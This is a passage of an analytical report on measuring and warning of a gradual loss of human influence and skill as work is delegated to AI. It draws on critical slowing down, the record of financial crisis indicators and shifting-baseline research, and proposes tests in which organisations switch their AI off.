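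In theory, the signal disappears completely only if the measurement includes nothing from the part of the system that is tipping. But a warning that comes with 3% of the distance to the tipping point left may be no more useful than no warning. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, had already found that the usual signals can be absent in fairly simple ecological models. They concluded that a reliable warning requires detailed mathematical knowledge of the approaching tipping point, which people often gain only after the collapse.

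### What would recover, and from what?

To apply the method to delegation, an analyst must define the system's state, what disturbs it and what counts as recovery. In the translation ministry described earlier, the state could be the share of documents that people translate without AI. The outside conditions would be the price and quality of AI translation.

Suppose people normally translate 90% of a ministry's documents. During a flu outbreak, managers send more of them to AI, and the human share falls to 70%. When the translators return, the share climbs back towards 90%. If that recovery took two weeks after one outbreak and two months after a similar one three years later, the ministry's reliance on people would be losing stability.

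Once the ministry has switched to AI, fast recovery from a disruption is a sign that its reliance on AI is stable, rather than its use of human translators. Suppose an outage sends documents back to the few remaining translators. If the ministry returns to AI within an hour of the service coming back, it is further from taking the work back than it would be if managers hesitated. Recovery could therefore be as fast as ever in a ministry that has already tipped.

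Even in a simple model, whether critical slowing down can be detected depends on what is measured. In *The enrichment paradox*, when people have full capability, a small amount of delegation fades at a rate of 0.5 × (1 − K), where K is AI capability. This rate falls from 0.25 to 0.05 per step as K rises from 0.5 to 0.9, which is critical slowing down. But if people stop delegating, their skill recovers at the same speed whatever AI can do, so measuring only how fast people relearn would give no warning.

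### Checking the four conditions

The standard method assumes, first, that a stable state slowly loses its stability. An industry might lose its human skills this way, as fewer experts remain to train beginners, but a single employer might not. The ministry, for example, switches to AI when a manager compares two prices and signs a contract, and there is no reason for its translators' work to fluctuate differently in the months before. Human influence might also decline steadily, without a tipping point.

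The second condition is that disturbances are small and simple. Staff illness and busy weeks meet it, but companies also face new AI models, legal rulings and instructions from senior management, such as the technology chief's order to double output at the software company that He et al. studied. Such events are large, push mostly in one direction and affect many teams at once. If they became more frequent, variance could rise, as it did in the stock markets, without recovery slowing.

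Outside conditions should also change slowly compared with the system's own response. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues, 2025) lists a clear gap between these two speeds among its requirements for a skilful warning. With AI, outside conditions may change faster than the system responds. Human review at that software company declined within a year, while training a new specialist takes several years in many professions. Van der Bolt and colleagues found signals hardest to detect when a slow system faces rapid outside change.

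The same condition requires a steady direction of change, and a chain of tipping points would violate it. Ashwin and colleagues simulated a slow system that drives a faster one. When the slow system tipped, it could push the fast one over its own threshold, and any warning for the fast one came only while the slow one was already tipping. If people's loss of economic influence later weakened their political influence, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, there might be little sign of political trouble until the economic change was well under way.

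### How much a survey could reveal

The remaining condition is enough good data. A fortnightly survey of firms' AI use that began in September 2023 would have about 80 values by October 2026. With a window of 40 values, the analyst has only two windows that do not overlap. The usual approximation for the margin of error of an autocorrelation ρ, estimated from n values, is:

**margin of error = 1.96 × √((1 − ρ²)/n)**

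An autocorrelation of 0.5 estimated from 40 values has a margin of error of about ±0.27, so the true value could be anywhere from 0.23 to 0.77. The system could therefore take anywhere from one to five weeks to recover halfway from a disturbance.

The analyst would need to see autocorrelation go from 0.5 to about 0.82 between the two windows to be confident that it had risen. The recovery rate would then have fallen by about 70%. Near a fold, that happens only after the system has covered more than 90% of the distance to the tipping point.

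Narrowing the margin to ±0.1 takes about 290 values, or 11 years of fortnightly surveys. Collecting the 2,500 values used in the simulations of slow systems would take 96 years. If the survey had changed its question in November 2025, as the Census Bureau did, the data would be split into an older part with about 56 values and a newer part with too few to fill one window.

Sampling error also weakens the signal, because random errors in one round are unrelated to those in the next. If these errors made up half of the variance, a true autocorrelation of 0.9 would appear as 0.45.

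Companies could supply daily or hourly records of who did each piece of work. These would help detect slowing down if the system recovers within hours or days, as a customer service team might after a busy morning, but they would not help much with skills that take months to rebuild. Measuring far more often than a system changes adds little information, a point Van der Bolt and colleagues make about measuring ocean temperature every millisecond.

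### Switching AI off

An employer can measure the speed of recovery directly by switching its AI off, rather than inferring it from natural fluctuations. It can also repeat the test with many teams, including those expected to do well, which avoids the bias that Boettiger and Hastings describe.

Some disturbances are unplanned. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) reports that incidents in these services at Microsoft rose nearly tenfold after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, compared with the period of its predecessor. Most had a low impact on customers, so many would be too small to show how people work without AI. A serious outage is more informative, particularly if researchers can compare companies that use the failed service with similar companies that use another.

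Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 was a longer interruption. *Beyond Code* (2025), a study of the ban, found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output, although people closed fewer issues (reported faults and requests in software projects). It examined only the immediate aftermath. The result is mildly reassuring about 2023, but few people had used these tools for long by then, so it does not show how staff would cope after five years of relying on AI.

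Such a test should last more than a day. The invented figures below show a team's output without AI as a percentage of its normal output with AI.

| Days without AI | Quick recovery | Slow recovery | Lasting loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 75% | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | 83% | 69% | 68% |
| 4 | 88% | 75% | 69% |
| 8 | 90% | 83% | 70% |

The team that recovers slowly and the team with a lasting loss look the same after one day but are 13 points apart after eight. The first could probably take its work back given a few weeks, while the second would need retraining or new staff. Most outages end within hours, so they would show only the first row or two.

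### A test with controls

The yearly test suggested earlier for a tax office would be more informative with a control group. Suppose 40 teams use AI to check returns. Each year the office chooses 20 at random to work without AI for eight working days, while the other 20 keep using it. The comparison allows for busy seasons and changes in tax law, which affect both groups. If the standard deviation of output between teams is normally 10 percentage points, the difference between the groups is accurate to about ±6 points, and the change in that difference between two years to about ±9. Measurements on the eighth day could then detect a shift from quick recovery to lasting loss. The test could also distinguish quick from slow recovery on the fourth day, but not on the eighth.

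The office would have to measure accuracy as well as output, since staff could keep up their output by checking less carefully. It could measure accuracy by planting the same number of errors in each group's returns. It would also need to stop people from using AI on their own phones, and to count the work they put off until the AI was available again.

Teams that know the test date can prepare instructions and bring in experienced colleagues, so an announced test shows how the office would handle a planned return to human work, while an unannounced one shows how it would handle a sudden failure. Hospitals could not safely run either test on urgent cases, but they could use old scans with known diagnoses.

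Each test also gives staff practice, so tested teams might score better the next year while untested teams get worse. The office could account for this by holding some teams back and testing a few of them for the first time each year. It should also record how long staff have worked there, because performance may fall when experienced people retire, even if nobody has forgotten anything.

The office could base a trigger level on slower or less complete recovery from year to year, even though this would not show whether a tipping point was near. For example, it might start retraining if teams without AI could not reach 80% of normal output within eight days.

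Testing one organisation at a time can still miss a dependence that many share. In the earlier X-ray example, all 20 hospitals could pass separate tests by borrowing radiologists from one another. Switching off the AI in several hospitals at once, using old scans instead of urgent cases, would show whether the region had enough radiologists to read scans without it.

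## How financial early-warning systems have performed

Economists have set trigger levels for financial crises since the 1990s. Finance is a favourable test of trigger levels because economists have more evidence to work from than people who monitor lakes or tax offices. Dozens of countries have had currency or banking crises since 1970, and most kept monthly records of trade, lending and exchange rates beforehand.

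### The signals method

In a currency crisis, a country's currency suddenly loses much of its value, or the central bank spends much of its foreign reserves defending it. *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, 1998) proposed tracking monthly indicators, such as exports and share prices, each with its own threshold. An indicator gives a signal when it crosses its threshold. The signal is correct if a crisis begins within 24 months and a false alarm otherwise.

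Each threshold is a percentile of a country's own history, because a fall that is alarming in one country may be routine in another. In an example from *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* (Edison, 2000), a yearly fall in reserves counts as a signal if it is among the worst 10% in the country's record. The threshold was a fall of 9.2% in Thailand and 49.5% in Mexico.

To choose the percentile, researchers sort every month into one of four groups. The figures below are for an invented country with 300 months of data and four crises, so 96 months fall in the 24 months before a crisis.

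| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | 18 (A) | 12 (B) |
| No signal | 78 (C) | 192 (D) |

**noise-to-signal ratio = [B/(B + D)] / [A/(A + C)]**

The indicator gives a signal in 5.9% of quiet months and 18.8% of pre-crisis months, a ratio of 0.31. A useless indicator would have a ratio of 1. Of the 30 signals, 60% come before a crisis, compared with 32% of all months.

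Researchers try several percentiles and keep the one with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio, which tends to favour strict thresholds. Suppose that loosening the threshold from the worst 10% of months to the worst 20% gave 30 correct signals and 30 false ones. The indicator would then signal in 31% of pre-crisis months, but the ratio would rise to 0.47, so researchers would keep the stricter threshold. Edison searched between 10% and 20%, and most indicators ended up at 10%, the strictest level allowed. A government that feared missed events more than false alarms would want a looser threshold.

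By this ratio, the best indicator in the original study was the real exchange rate (the exchange rate adjusted for prices) compared with its trend. Its ratio was 0.19, but it gave a signal before only 57% of crises. Exports had a worse ratio, 0.42, but gave a signal before 85%. Later versions of the method combine the indicators into one score, giving more weight to those with lower ratios, and look up how often a crisis followed similar scores in the past.

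Banking crises were harder to predict than currency crises. *Early Warning System* (Reinhart, Goldstein and Kaminsky, 2000) applied the method to 87 currency crises and 29 banking crises. For 11 of the 15 monthly indicators, a signal raised the probability of a banking crisis by less than five percentage points. There were fewer banking crises to learn from, and someone had to judge when a troubled banking system had entered a crisis. Dating a loss of human influence would require the same kind of judgment.

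Reinhart and colleagues also cite a study of individual banks in Colombia, Mexico and Venezuela. Banks' capital relative to their risks, a standard official measure of safety, gave signals 2.86 times as often in quiet periods as before trouble. The gap between a bank's lending and deposit rates did much better, with a ratio of 0.28.

### The Asian crisis of 1997

Thailand gave up its fixed exchange rate in July 1997, and crises followed in Indonesia, Malaysia and South Korea. In *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, Berg and Pattillo (1999) asked how useful three existing models would have been to an economist in late 1996. They estimated each model with earlier data and compared its forecasts with what happened.

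The signals method did best. It produced 460 monthly forecasts for individual countries, 122 of them for months in the two years before a crisis.

| Alarm if the estimated probability is above | Correct alarms | False alarms | Pre-crisis months detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 31 | 52 | 25% |
| 50% | 5 | 1 | 4% |

With the 25% cutoff, a crisis followed 37% of alarms and 24% of months without an alarm. The forecasts were better than guessing, but an official who relied on them would have focused on some of the wrong countries. During 1996 the model put the risk of a crisis above 30% in Brazil and the Philippines, and below 17% in Thailand and Indonesia.

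The other two models gave no useful ranking of which countries would suffer most. One used yearly data and defined a crisis as a large fall in the currency over the year. By that definition, no Asian country had a crisis in 1997, because the currencies fell too late in the year.

Economists found better indicators with hindsight. In mid-1997 South Korea's short-term foreign debt was 300% of its reserves, Indonesia's was 160% and Thailand's was 107%. None of the three models had used this ratio. Edison added it and found that it had risen rapidly before 11 of 12 earlier crises, though only eight countries had the data. It would still have missed the danger in Malaysia, where the ratio was just 55%.

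One of the failed models also seemed to work after another economist made seemingly small changes to it in 1998. Berg and Pattillo concluded that only crises that occur after a model is designed are a tough enough test. The same caution applies to any indicator of human influence that researchers choose because it fits a case they already know.

New data can change which past events count as crises. Edison defined a crisis as pressure on a currency far above the country's average. With data up to April 1995, Malaysia had five crises, which helped to set the warning thresholds. When Edison added data from the late 1990s, the upheaval of 1997 raised the cutoff for a crisis so much that the five earlier events no longer counted and 1997 was Malaysia's only crisis.

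The International Monetary Fund (IMF) began tracking several crisis-prediction models in 1999. Berg, Borensztein and Pattillo (2005), in *Assessing Early Warning Systems*, report that one long-horizon model predicted crises better than guesswork, credit ratings and private analysts' risk scores. The evidence on the other long-horizon model was unclear, and two short-horizon models from private companies generally performed poorly. Edison's view seems about right: these models help identify countries that need a closer look, but they are poor at predicting when a crisis will happen and cannot replace ordinary scrutiny.

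### What people expected before 2008

The next major crisis began in the United States, which the models for emerging markets did not cover. In March 2007 Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve, told Congress that the trouble in subprime mortgages (home loans to people with weak credit) seemed likely to be contained. A month later the IMF forecast continued strong global growth and judged that the risks had eased over the previous six months. The IMF's evaluation office later blamed failings that included groupthink and a belief that large rich economies were unlikely to have a major crisis.

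Some economists warned about risks in the financial system before the 2008 crisis. In 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then the IMF's chief economist, told a conference of central bankers that pay in the financial industry encouraged people to take rare but severe risks. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, called the premise slightly Luddite. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, had worried for years about credit and asset prices rising together. But other respected economists were warning that the US trade deficit would cause the dollar to collapse, which did not happen. An official in 2006 would have struggled to tell which warning to act on.

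In *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis*, Rose and Spiegel (2009) tested whether earlier data could explain which countries the crisis hit hardest. They measured severity by combining changes in output, share prices, credit ratings and exchange rates during 2008. Across 107 countries, they looked for links between severity and more than 60 possible causes from 2006 or earlier, such as bank regulation, house prices and foreign reserves. Most of the commonly cited causes had no detectable link. Rose and Spiegel were therefore sceptical of early-warning systems, which have to predict when a crisis will strike as well as where.

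Rose and Spiegel (2011), in *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the Crisis*, tried other measures of the crisis's severity and other groups of countries. They still found few reliable indicators, although richer countries seemed to suffer more, and countries that earned more abroad than they spent there (a current account surplus) seemed better protected from slowdowns.

The 2009 study covered only conditions within each country, so it could have missed damage that spread across borders. Rose and Spiegel checked for this in a companion paper and found little evidence that countries with closer links to the United States fared worse. Their results are strong evidence against using a long list of national statistics to rank countries before an unfamiliar crisis, but weaker evidence against forecasting in general, because they concern a single worldwide event.

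After 2008 the IMF adopted a less ambitious approach that does not require forecasting the date of a crisis. The IMF's *Forewarned Is Forearmed* (2010) describes an Early Warning Exercise run with the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The exercise covers rich countries as well as emerging markets. Staff identify unlikely but severe risks, explain how to recognise them as they emerge, and specify what policies would have to change, which gives officials a response to consider.

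### Evidence that crises are partly predictable

Across many crises, a simple combination of two indicators does much better than the 2008 results suggest. In *Predictable Financial Crises*, Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues looked for periods when credit and asset prices had both grown rapidly over the previous three years. They used share prices for companies and home prices for households.

"Predictable Financial Crises" (2022) places a country in the "R-zone", short for red zone, when credit growth is in the top fifth of all observations and asset price growth is in the top third. The probability of a financial crisis within the next three years is then about 40%, compared with roughly 7% in normal times.

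About six in ten such warnings are therefore false over that period, but the warnings can still justify a response. By the cost rule given earlier, a measure that costs less than 7% of the loss it would avoid is worth having even in normal times. One that costs between 7% and 40% is worth introducing in the R-zone. VoxEU's *Predictable financial crises* favours putting a little more effort into restraining credit booms early and a little less into fighting crises once they begin.

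These findings can be consistent with those of Rose and Spiegel, because the two studies asked different questions. Greenwood and colleagues used decades of data to ask how often a crisis follows a credit boom, while Rose and Spiegel asked which countries would suffer most once a crisis had gone global. A worldwide recession may hurt even a country that had no boom. But Greenwood and colleagues chose their indicator after 2008, already knowing that a credit boom had preceded the crash. By Berg and Pattillo's standard, the indicator should be judged on the crises that have happened since, and there have been few.

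### The credit gap and the capital buffer

Bank regulators have turned a similar idea into a formal trigger. SEACEN's *Credit where credit is due* explains that in 2010 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, published guidelines for an extra layer of bank capital called the countercyclical capital buffer. Capital absorbs a bank's losses before its depositors lose anything. Banks build up the buffer while credit is booming and can draw on it in a crisis.

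The guide for setting the buffer is the credit-to-GDP gap. Analysts divide the total credit owed by households and companies by GDP, then subtract the ratio's long-run trend. They estimate the trend with a Hodrick–Prescott filter, which finds the line that makes this total as small as possible:

**sum of (ratio − trend)² + λ × sum of (change in the trend's slope)²**

The first part keeps the trend close to the data, and the second keeps it smooth. The Basel guide sets λ at 400,000 for quarterly data, so the trend bends very slowly. Each quarter's estimate uses only the data available by then.

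The buffer starts when the gap reaches 2 percentage points and tops out at 10 points. In between, it rises in a straight line:

**buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2)/8**

The buffer is a percentage of the bank's assets, weighted by their risk. If credit is 156% of GDP and the trend is 150%, the gap is 6 points and the buffer is 1.25%. Banks normally get up to a year to comply, so a warning two or three years before a crisis would give them enough time.

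The latest part of a trend is the least certain. Suppose credit reaches 160% of GDP in 2026 and the filter puts the trend at 150%. The gap is 10 points, so the guide calls for the full buffer. If credit keeps rising until 2031, rerunning the filter then might put the 2026 trend at 157%. The 2026 gap would shrink to 3 points and the buffer to 0.3%. In 2026 nobody could have known whether the rise was a boom or the start of a lasting change.

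Edge and Meisenzahl (2011), in *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time*, found that later revisions to the gap between the US credit-to-GDP ratio and its trend were as large as the gap itself. They traced most of the revisions to the estimated trend rather than to corrections in the underlying data, so better statistics would not have helped much. A measure of delegation to AI would have the same weakness if regulators compared it with its own trend, especially with only a few years of data.

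*The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* accepts many criticisms of the gap but defends it as a robust single indicator of growing financial vulnerability across many countries and crises. An indicator can be useful even if it measures the trend incorrectly, as long as the readings available at the time tended to rise before crises. This is a reasonable defence of the gap as a warning, but it is less help to a regulator deciding whether to set the buffer at 0.3% or 2.5%.

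Regulators treat the guide as advice. After 2008, British credit fell relative to GDP while the slow-moving trend stayed high, so the gap was negative for years and the guide's recommended buffer was zero. The Bank of England introduced one anyway. In March 2020, when the pandemic struck, the Bank cut the buffer from 1% to zero so that banks could keep lending. By July 2023 it was 2%. The Federal Reserve adopted its framework in 2016 and kept the buffer at zero through 2025.

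A growing number of regulators now want banks to hold some buffer even when credit growth looks normal, much like the standing safeguards described earlier. No credit indicator could have predicted the pandemic, but British banks had a buffer to use because their regulator had not waited for the credit gap to widen before requiring one.

### Two recession rules that raised doubtful alarms

The Sahm rule is designed to show that a US recession has begun. It gives a signal when the three-month average of the unemployment rate is at least 0.5 percentage points above its lowest value in the previous 12 months. The economist Claudia Sahm proposed it as a trigger for automatic payments to households, and the unemployment insurance bill described earlier uses much the same test.

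In July 2024 the three-month average unemployment rate was 4.13%, up from a low of 3.6%, so the Sahm rule signalled a recession. The economy kept growing for the rest of the year. Claudia Sahm, who devised the rule, had cautioned that it might be misleading because unemployment was rising partly as immigrants and other new workers looked for jobs. The unemployment figures were accurate, but layoffs explained less of the rise than in earlier recessions.

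The other rule uses the yield curve, which compares interest rates on government debt of different lengths. The curve is inverted when long-term rates, which are usually higher than short-term ones, fall below them. This often happens because investors expect the central bank to cut rates in a weakening economy. The US curve had inverted before every recession since the late 1960s. It inverted again in 2022 and stayed inverted for most of the next two years, yet the economy grew in both 2023 and 2024.

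One explanation is that investors expected falling inflation to bring rate cuts, with or without a recession. Models that rely mainly on the yield curve can also overstate the risk of recession when they leave out other economic conditions, and they did so by an unusually large amount in 2022. Without a deadline, such as the 24 months in the signals method, an inversion could never count as a false alarm, because supporters could always reply that recessions sometimes take a long time to arrive.

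### Machine learning

Machine-learning models can find combinations of indicators that a person would not think to try, but they can also fit coincidences in past data, especially when the data include few crises. Two large studies compared these models with logistic regression, an older, simpler statistical method, and reached different conclusions. In a 2019 study of banking crises in 15 rich countries, Johannes Beutel, Sophia List and Gregor von Schweinitz found that machine-learning models fitted past data better than logistic regression but generally predicted later crises worse. Kristina Bluwstein and colleagues used data from 17 countries going back to 1870 and found that most of their machine-learning models beat logistic regression on data not used to fit them.

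More recent work on recessions suggests that simplifying the data may help as much as using a more complex model. Billakanti and Shin (2025), in *At-Risk Transformation for U.S. Recession Prediction*, replaced each economic measure with a yes-or-no indicator of whether it was unusually weak, setting the thresholds using only the training data. On a large set of monthly US data, these indicators consistently improved forecasts for periods outside the training data and often made simple linear models competitive with flexible machine-learning ones.

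The result supports the basic idea of the signals method, that crossing a threshold can be more informative than a small movement on either side of it. The shortage of events remains, however, because the United States has had only nine recessions since 1960, and monthly data only add more observations of those nine.

### Applying these methods to human influence

The signals method cannot set a threshold for the loss of human influence to AI because there are no past cases. A and C in the first table are therefore both zero, which makes the noise-to-signal ratio undefined. Researchers also could not count false alarms with confidence, since a signal given today might turn out to be correct.

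Researchers could use the method on smaller, more frequent losses. In the tax office example, the event could be the first year in which teams without AI fail to reach 80% of normal output within eight days. If 200 offices ran the test each year, researchers could compare the two years before each failure with records from offices that passed. They might find that offices tend to fail after they hire fewer beginners or have fewer staff correcting the AI's work.

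Even then, the first results would be imprecise. If an indicator gave a signal before 14 of 20 failures, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 48% to 85%. With 87 events, as in the study of currency crises, the same success rate would give a range of about 60% to 79%. A threshold based on such tests would apply to similar offices, but it would not show when a whole society was close to losing control, just as data on individual banks cannot show when a worldwide crash will happen.

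People may also change their behaviour once they know which indicator regulators are watching. Berg and Pattillo note that a warning system might stop working once it is published, because governments act on it. They also note that policymakers tend to respond to the most obvious indicators from the previous crisis. A government worried about AI may similarly watch unemployment, because mass job losses are the economic harm it knows best.

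Researchers can still adopt the stricter practices used in testing financial warning systems. They can publish an indicator, its trigger level and its deadline before the results are known, keep the original readings when they revise the data, and count every alarm.

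## Which reference point gradual change should be measured against

Analysts can miss a slow loss, even with an accurate indicator and a sensible trigger level, if they compare each figure only with the recent past. Every measure of change needs a reference point, which is the past, expected or desired state used for comparison. One measure that Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking is how wealth is split between industries that rely on AI and those that rely on people. To interpret it, analysts would have to choose an earlier, expected or desired split to compare it with.

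### Shifting baselines

In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly argued that each generation of fisheries scientists takes as normal the fish stocks that existed when its members began their careers, and measures later losses from there. The next generation starts with smaller stocks and treats those as normal. Each generation may therefore measure its own losses correctly while no one measures the total decline. Pauly called this shifting baseline syndrome. One of his examples was a colleague's grandfather, who complained in the 1920s about bluefin tuna getting tangled in his mackerel nets off Denmark, where tuna later became rare.

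Something similar could happen with AI. A tax inspector who started in 2015 may remember working through difficult cases alone, while one who starts in 2030 may think inspectors have always worked by checking an AI system's answers.

Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery*, distinguish two kinds of forgetting. In generational amnesia, people judge by their own experience and do not pass it on to the next generation. In personal amnesia, people who lived through a change come to believe that things were always as they are now. An employer can counter generational amnesia by asking older staff what the work used to involve, but personal amnesia makes their answers unreliable.

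A late starting point can also exaggerate a recovery. Gao and colleagues studied a district of Harbin, China, where the local river had 79 species of fish in the 1970s, 34 in 2000 and 64 in 2020. The 2020 count is 88% higher than in 2000 but 19% lower than in the 1970s.

### How strong the evidence is

*Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) reviewed 73 studies of how people of different ages see environmental change. In 55 of the 64 measures that pointed clearly in one direction (86%), older people remembered a better environment or saw more decline than younger people did. In one Brazilian fishing community, studied in *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries*, 73% of the older fishers who used beach nets recognised a species of shark as overfished, while beginners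 thought it was naturally rare there.

The 86% figure shows how common the pattern is in published studies, but not how large it is. Soga and Gaston counted the direction of each result, whatever its size or statistical significance. The studies averaged 2 out of 5 for quality. The pattern was most common in research on natural resources, mainly fisheries, where it appeared in 22 of 23 clear measures. Soga and Gaston suspect that some researchers in this field did not publish studies that found no effect.

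A difference between young and old also does not prove that the young are wrong, because older people may remember the past as better than it was. To find out, researchers have to compare what people say with records. *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* surveyed the British public on long-term changes in ten bird species. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020), the researchers found generational amnesia, and personal amnesia in a few participants, who knew how common the birds were now but remembered no change. They also asked about three declining species in more detail. Older people judged the decline of two of them, the house sparrow and the tree pipit, more accurately and were more likely to support protecting those birds.

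The effect seems much weaker among people who manage wildlife. *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome* (2021) describes interviews with 44 professionals and volunteers who monitor birds or set conservation targets in England. Their experience had no significant effect on their estimates of current and past bird numbers, or on how many birds they thought there should be. The sample was small, but the researchers calculated that any effect a larger one revealed would be too small to matter much in practice. Perhaps these people relied on monitoring data instead of memory. If so, an agency that keeps good records of human influence may be fairly safe from shifting baselines, even if the public is not.

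People may not notice that a system is changing even when they deal with it every day. Gao and colleagues surveyed 1,018 Harbin residents and compared their answers with measurements of habitat, water quality and fish. In most cases, direct contact with nature did not give people a better understanding of it, though a deeper interest in local nature did. People who use AI every day may likewise fail to notice how far their role has changed.

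### How quickly the unusual becomes normal

Baselines can shift much faster than one generation replaces another. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) used 2.18 billion geolocated Twitter posts from March 2014 to November 2016 to study how quickly Americans get used to unusual temperatures. They compared the number of posts about the weather in each county and week with local temperatures over the previous 15 years. Some places had warmed or cooled more than others since the 1980s, so they could test whether people commented less on unusual weather after experiencing it repeatedly.

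People posted more about the weather when it was 3°C colder than the 1980s average, but this effect disappeared after about five years of such cold. Comments on unusual heat faded even faster, although that estimate is less precise. People seemed to base their idea of normal weather on the weather of two to eight years earlier, especially the more recent of those years.

The weather still affected people after they had stopped commenting on it. Moore and colleagues measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather and found that extreme temperatures still made them more negative after five to ten years of exposure. Similarly, if staff stop complaining that they cannot question an AI's decisions, a manager would need separate evidence, such as a test with planted errors, to know whether they had regained control or just got used to losing it.

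Moore and colleagues then applied this shifting baseline to 40 climate simulations of a high-emissions future. Measured against 1981–2010, the United States became much hotter over the century. Measured against the shifting baseline, temperatures were only slightly above normal, and in 26% of years they were below it. The reason is simple arithmetic. When something changes by the same amount every year:

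**gap from the baseline = yearly change × average age of the baseline**

If temperatures rise by 0.05°C a year and people compare them with weather from an average of four years earlier, the difference is 0.2°C after 20 years of warming and still 0.2°C after 80.

The study covers average temperatures, and Moore and colleagues think people may not get used to floods or wildfires as easily. This suggests that a dramatic AI failure might hold public attention when a steady rise in delegation to AI would not. The study also uses how often people post about the weather to judge whether they notice climate change, which is an indirect measure.

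### Yes-or-no data

How analysts display a gradual change also affects how large it seems. *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change* (Liu, Snell and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people saw 80 years of data for a fictional town. Some saw a graph of average winter temperatures, and others saw whether the lake had frozen each year. The researchers matched the graphs so that the trends were equally strong. People who saw the lake data rated the impact of climate change at 7.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.6 for those who saw temperatures. They also thought the temperature had changed more, though they had seen no temperatures. With data from five real lakes, the ratings were 7.8 and 6.7.

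A second experiment suggested one reason. The data changed gradually, but 73% of those who saw the lake graphs thought there was a point of sudden change, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. People who saw such a point also rated the impact higher. A statistical model designed to detect sudden shifts was also more likely to find them in the lake data, probably because it could treat a gradual rise in temperature as normal variation between years. Emotion may also have contributed, since people may care more about losing a skating lake than about a temperature. But replacing the lake labels with temperature labels on the same yes-or-no data made a difference only where the trend was unclear.

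A tax office could use this effect by reporting each year whether its staff had passed the test of working without AI. The public would probably find "passed in 2027, failed in 2028" easier to grasp than a fall from 81% to 79% of normal output. But this would make a small change look like a collapse and hide an earlier fall from 100% to 81%, so the office should publish the percentage as well. Liu and colleagues showed people all the data in one sitting, so yes-or-no figures might lose their effect if people saw one each year. They also did not test whether seeing the data led people to act.

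### Four reference points compared

Suppose an index of what an office's staff can do without AI has long been stable at 100, then falls by 3% a year for ten years. It ends at 100 × 0.97¹⁰, or about 74. Analysts could compare it with:

- **A fixed past date**, here the year before the fall began.
- **A moving average**, here of the previous five years. A comparison with the previous year alone is the shortest version.
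- **A forecast without AI**. Suppose the index would have fallen by 1% a year anyway as experienced staff retired.
- **A minimum** that people have decided to keep, here 80.

| Reference point | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed past date | 3% below | 14% below | 26% below |
| Previous year | 3% below | 3% below | 3% below |
| Five-year moving average | 3% below | 9% below | 9% below |
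| Forecast without AI | 2% below | 10% below | 18% below |
| Minimum of 80 | 17 points above | 6 points above | 6 points below |

If the office had promised to act when the index was 10% below its reference point, it would act in year 4 if it measured against the fixed date, in year 6 if it used the forecast, and never if it used the moving average or the previous year.

A moving average is still useful for noticing that a decline has sped up. If the yearly fall went from 3% to 6%, a comparison with the previous year would show the change immediately. But old losses eventually drop out of the average. If the index stopped falling at 74 and stayed there, five years later the moving average would show no loss, even though staff had regained nothing. The slow-moving trend that bank regulators use to judge credit growth has a milder form of the same weakness.

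Measuring against a fixed date shows the total loss since then, but the comparison becomes less relevant as the work changes. An index with a 1980 baseline might count the loss of skills that nobody needs any more, such as keeping accounts on paper.

A forecast without AI comes closest to showing what AI has caused but is the hardest to get right. The dispute over whether AI or remote work has reduced junior hiring shows how much the result depends on what else the forecast includes. The forecast also becomes harder to check as fewer comparable offices work without AI. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) adds that human behaviour and norms are not a fixed standard for judging AI, because the tools people use change them. Losses with other causes also still count. In the example, staff are 26% less capable than they were, even if AI explains only part of the decline.

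A minimum shows whether people still have enough influence, but by the time the index falls below it, the office has no time left to prepare. The office can solve this by working backwards from the minimum:

**trigger level = minimum/(1 − yearly fall)^years needed**

If retraining takes three years and up to a year passes between measurements, the office needs four years' warning. The trigger level is then 80/0.97⁴, or about 90. The index drops below 90 in year 4, and the retraining ends in year 7, when the index would still be at 81. If the decline sped up, the office would have to raise the trigger level, so it has good reason to track the yearly change too.

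### Whose past, and whose minimum?

Using a past date as the reference point may preserve a state that was already bad. According to the Solutions Journal, some laws require fisheries to rebuild stocks to their level of, say, 20 years earlier, when they were already depleted. Measuring delegation to AI has the same problem. At the software company described earlier, the share of changes with human review had fallen from 89% to 68% by April 2026. If an auditor started measuring then and the share later fell to 60%, they would record a loss of 8 percentage points instead of 29. Even at the earlier date, AI already reviewed some changes.

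The past may also have been unjust. An analyst who used Britain in 1900 as the standard for political influence would treat it as normal that women could not vote for Parliament. If a small group of officials loses influence, everyone else could gain. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* proposes a scale of human agency from 0 to 1, but acknowledges that the score depends on value judgements about which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count. The score also does not show how that influence is divided among people.

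A stated minimum avoids copying an unjust past, because people can set it higher than what they had before. For example, they might decide that anyone who is refused a state benefit must be able to put their case to an official who can reverse the decision, even if few claimants could do so before AI.

Agreeing on such a minimum is a political problem. An AI company may want a low minimum and a trade union a high one, and data can't show which is right. The same dispute would arise over the minimum that Moon and Boudreaux suggest for human participation in important decisions. The best argument for using a past date is probably that people may find it easier to agree on "no worse than 2022" than on an ideal.

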